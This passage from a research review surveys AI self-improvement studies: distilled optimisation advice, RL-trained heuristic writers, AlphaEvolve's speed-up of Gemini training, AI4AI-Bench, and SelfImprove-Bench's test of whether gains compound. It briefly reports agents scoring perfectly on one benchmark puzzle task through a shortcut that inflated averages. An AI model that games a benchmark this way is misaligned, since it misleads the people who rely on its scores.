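In each round of practice, the agent wrote a new optimisation program, which competed with the champion on fresh functions. After the final champion passed a separate check, the agent read the champion's code and the full practice record and wrote 197 words of advice, which the researchers then froze. The advice was to test points near the best one so far, to make each test as different as possible from the others, and to study how inputs interact only if enough evaluations remain.

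Other models used the advice to choose points themselves, without running the program. These are their average regrets on functions like those in the practice rounds:

| Model | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash, 30 functions | 69.5 | 36.0 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, 30 functions | 116.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini Pro, 10 functions | 77.5 | 21.4 |

Flash's regret fell by 48%, and it improved on 27 of the 30 functions. The same advice cut Claude Sonnet's regret by 43% and 49% on two families of functions, so its benefit was not limited to Google's models.

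The exact wording may not matter much. Flash did about as well with a one-sentence version, or with a list of tips written by a person, as with the full text. However, the human tips made Flash-Lite much worse, raising its regret from 85.9 to 142.4. The distilled text made no clear difference to Flash-Lite once it could run code and reason for longer. A second practice run produced a different program and text with similar results, and a third produced a program that failed the check.

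Some of the skill was lost in the translation to text. On the same ten functions, the champion program had a regret of 17.1, while Flash with the text had 32.9. An engineer who can run the program should probably use it instead of the text. The study also shows only a one-time gain, since the researchers wrote the text once and did not test whether it helped the agent write better optimisation programs in another round of practice.

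### Training the model on its heuristics

A loop can also use simulator scores to train the model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, do this during the search, with a model small enough to run on a single 24 GB graphics card. The model writes several heuristics for the same prompt, and each gets a reward. The training method then calculates

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

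A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write similar code. For example, if four answers receive rewards of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, their advantages are about 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71.

Invalid answers get rewards between −1 and −0.75, depending on how close they are to working. The reward for a valid heuristic depends on how that heuristic compares with the best one in the prompt. Otherwise, the model could earn a high reward by making a trivial change to a strong program.

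CALM trains its model for the problem it is solving, whereas *AHD Agent* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in advance to design heuristics for many problems. The 4-billion-parameter model practises on two kinds of problem with two kinds of solver. It decides when to examine the instances, compare its code with earlier attempts or use up an evaluation. Its reward is the final heuristic's improvement over a baseline.

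The next table compares the trained model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same framework, CALM, and the best of three older methods that used GPT-4o or DeepSeek. Each problem has 100 locations, and the figures are percentages above the reference cost. "Ant colony" is a solver that builds many partly random solutions, guided by the heuristic.

| Problem and solver | Trained model | DeepSeek in the same framework | CALM | Best older method |
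|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, step by step | 17.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Delivery routes, step by step | 21.2% | 24.6% | 36.3% | 26.6% |
| Travelling salesman, ant colony | 7.2% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Delivery routes, ant colony | 30.7% | 44.3% | 30.7% | 25.0% |
| Evaluations per search | 12–15 | 14–20 | 150 | 100 |

The trained model beat DeepSeek in all four cases, which is good evidence that the training helped. It didn't always find the best heuristic, but it needed far fewer evaluations than CALM or the older methods, which matters when the simulator is slow.

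Lv and colleagues report that the model matched or beat the leading methods across eight tasks, including four it was not trained on, which tests whether its training transfers. Their figures for CALM cover only how its heuristics perform on larger problems. When the number of cities rose from 100 to 200, the gap grew from 14.6% to 23.1% for CALM's step-by-step heuristic and from 17.1% to 19.0% for the trained model's heuristic.

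A model trained this way is better at running a loop that writes heuristics, because it was trained on that task. But AHD Agent's model does not design its own training, so there is no reason to expect a second round of training to improve the model more than the first did.

### Changing how models are trained

AlphaEvolve has already sped up the training of the models it runs on. The code that trains Gemini uses AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing matrix multiplications into blocks, described earlier. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule made the part of the code that uses it 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if that part takes up about 5% of training time.

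Every later training run that uses the rule takes less time, but the rule does not make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next speed-up. Google could use the saved computation to train a stronger model, though 1% would not make it much stronger. Even ten such savings in a row would cut training time by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say the feedback loop takes months.

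Hardware also limits how fast a fixed calculation can run. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that compounding would have to come mostly from better training algorithms, which let a model learn more from the same computation. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, tests whether agents can find such algorithms. An agent has four hours on one powerful chip to change the training code in a research project. The modified code then trains a new model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a fixed evaluator, hidden from the agent, scores that model.

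A score of 0.1 means the new model is as good as one trained with the original code, and 1 is the best possible result. Across 290 attempts, the average was 0.166, and 124 attempts (43%) scored below 0.1. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of the six systems, at 0.250.

Most agents adjusted settings such as the length of training. The 122 submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that didn't. Stronger agents were more likely to make such changes, so their ability may explain part of the difference. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

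One puzzle task had a large effect on the results because some agents got a perfect score on it by replacing reinforcement learning with training on correct moves. Claude Opus 5's best setting averaged 0.288 over all ten tasks but only 0.209 without the puzzle. This method requires calculating the correct moves, which is rarely possible for the open-ended work that coding agents do.

These agents sometimes improve a training algorithm, but not reliably. AI4AI-Bench also covers only one step of the cycle, because the newly trained models do not improve anything in turn.

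### Do the gains compound?

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, tested repeated self-improvement in six games. They compared three methods: one that edits a file of advice, one that also edits tools and code, and Hyperagents. The language model stayed fixed. With three methods and six games, there were 18 combinations:

| Test after the improvement rounds | Combinations that improved |
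|---|---|
| New instances of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder instances | 14 of 18 |

The improvements were often real, but agents also lost some earlier abilities. When they replayed earlier instances, they did worse than before in 8 of the 18 combinations. One method's score on a game's harder instances also fell from 1.0 to 0.6.

The agents got better at the games, but none of the 915 changes they kept affected the improver, even though Hyperagents had permission to edit it. About 88% of the changes were to prompts and memory, and the rest were to the scaffold's code.

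Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that repeated revision has diminishing returns as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same. On a public coding benchmark, the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. New tools could expand the set of reachable changes without altering the model, but Bobadilla-Suarez only proposes an experiment to test this.

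A plateau can also have other causes. Gains may shrink even while the improver is still getting better, because the tasks left unsolved after several rounds tend to be the hardest. The game may also be too hard for the model, as seemed likely in AAArena when a larger budget brought GLM-5.3 no gain in two games. Measuring imp@k for each round's improver, always with the same starting agent and budget, would distinguish between these explanations.

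Xu and colleagues ran the closest comparison so far in another experiment, on the game Combat. They applied the Hyperagents method to an existing scaffold and explicitly let it rewrite its improver. The original scaffold scored 0.751. With a fixed improver the score rose to 1.207, and with an editable one it rose to 1.326. If these figures are typical, a fixed improver achieves about four-fifths of the gain from an editable one. The ordinary version of Hyperagents, which kept no changes to its improver, scored higher than both, at 1.433.
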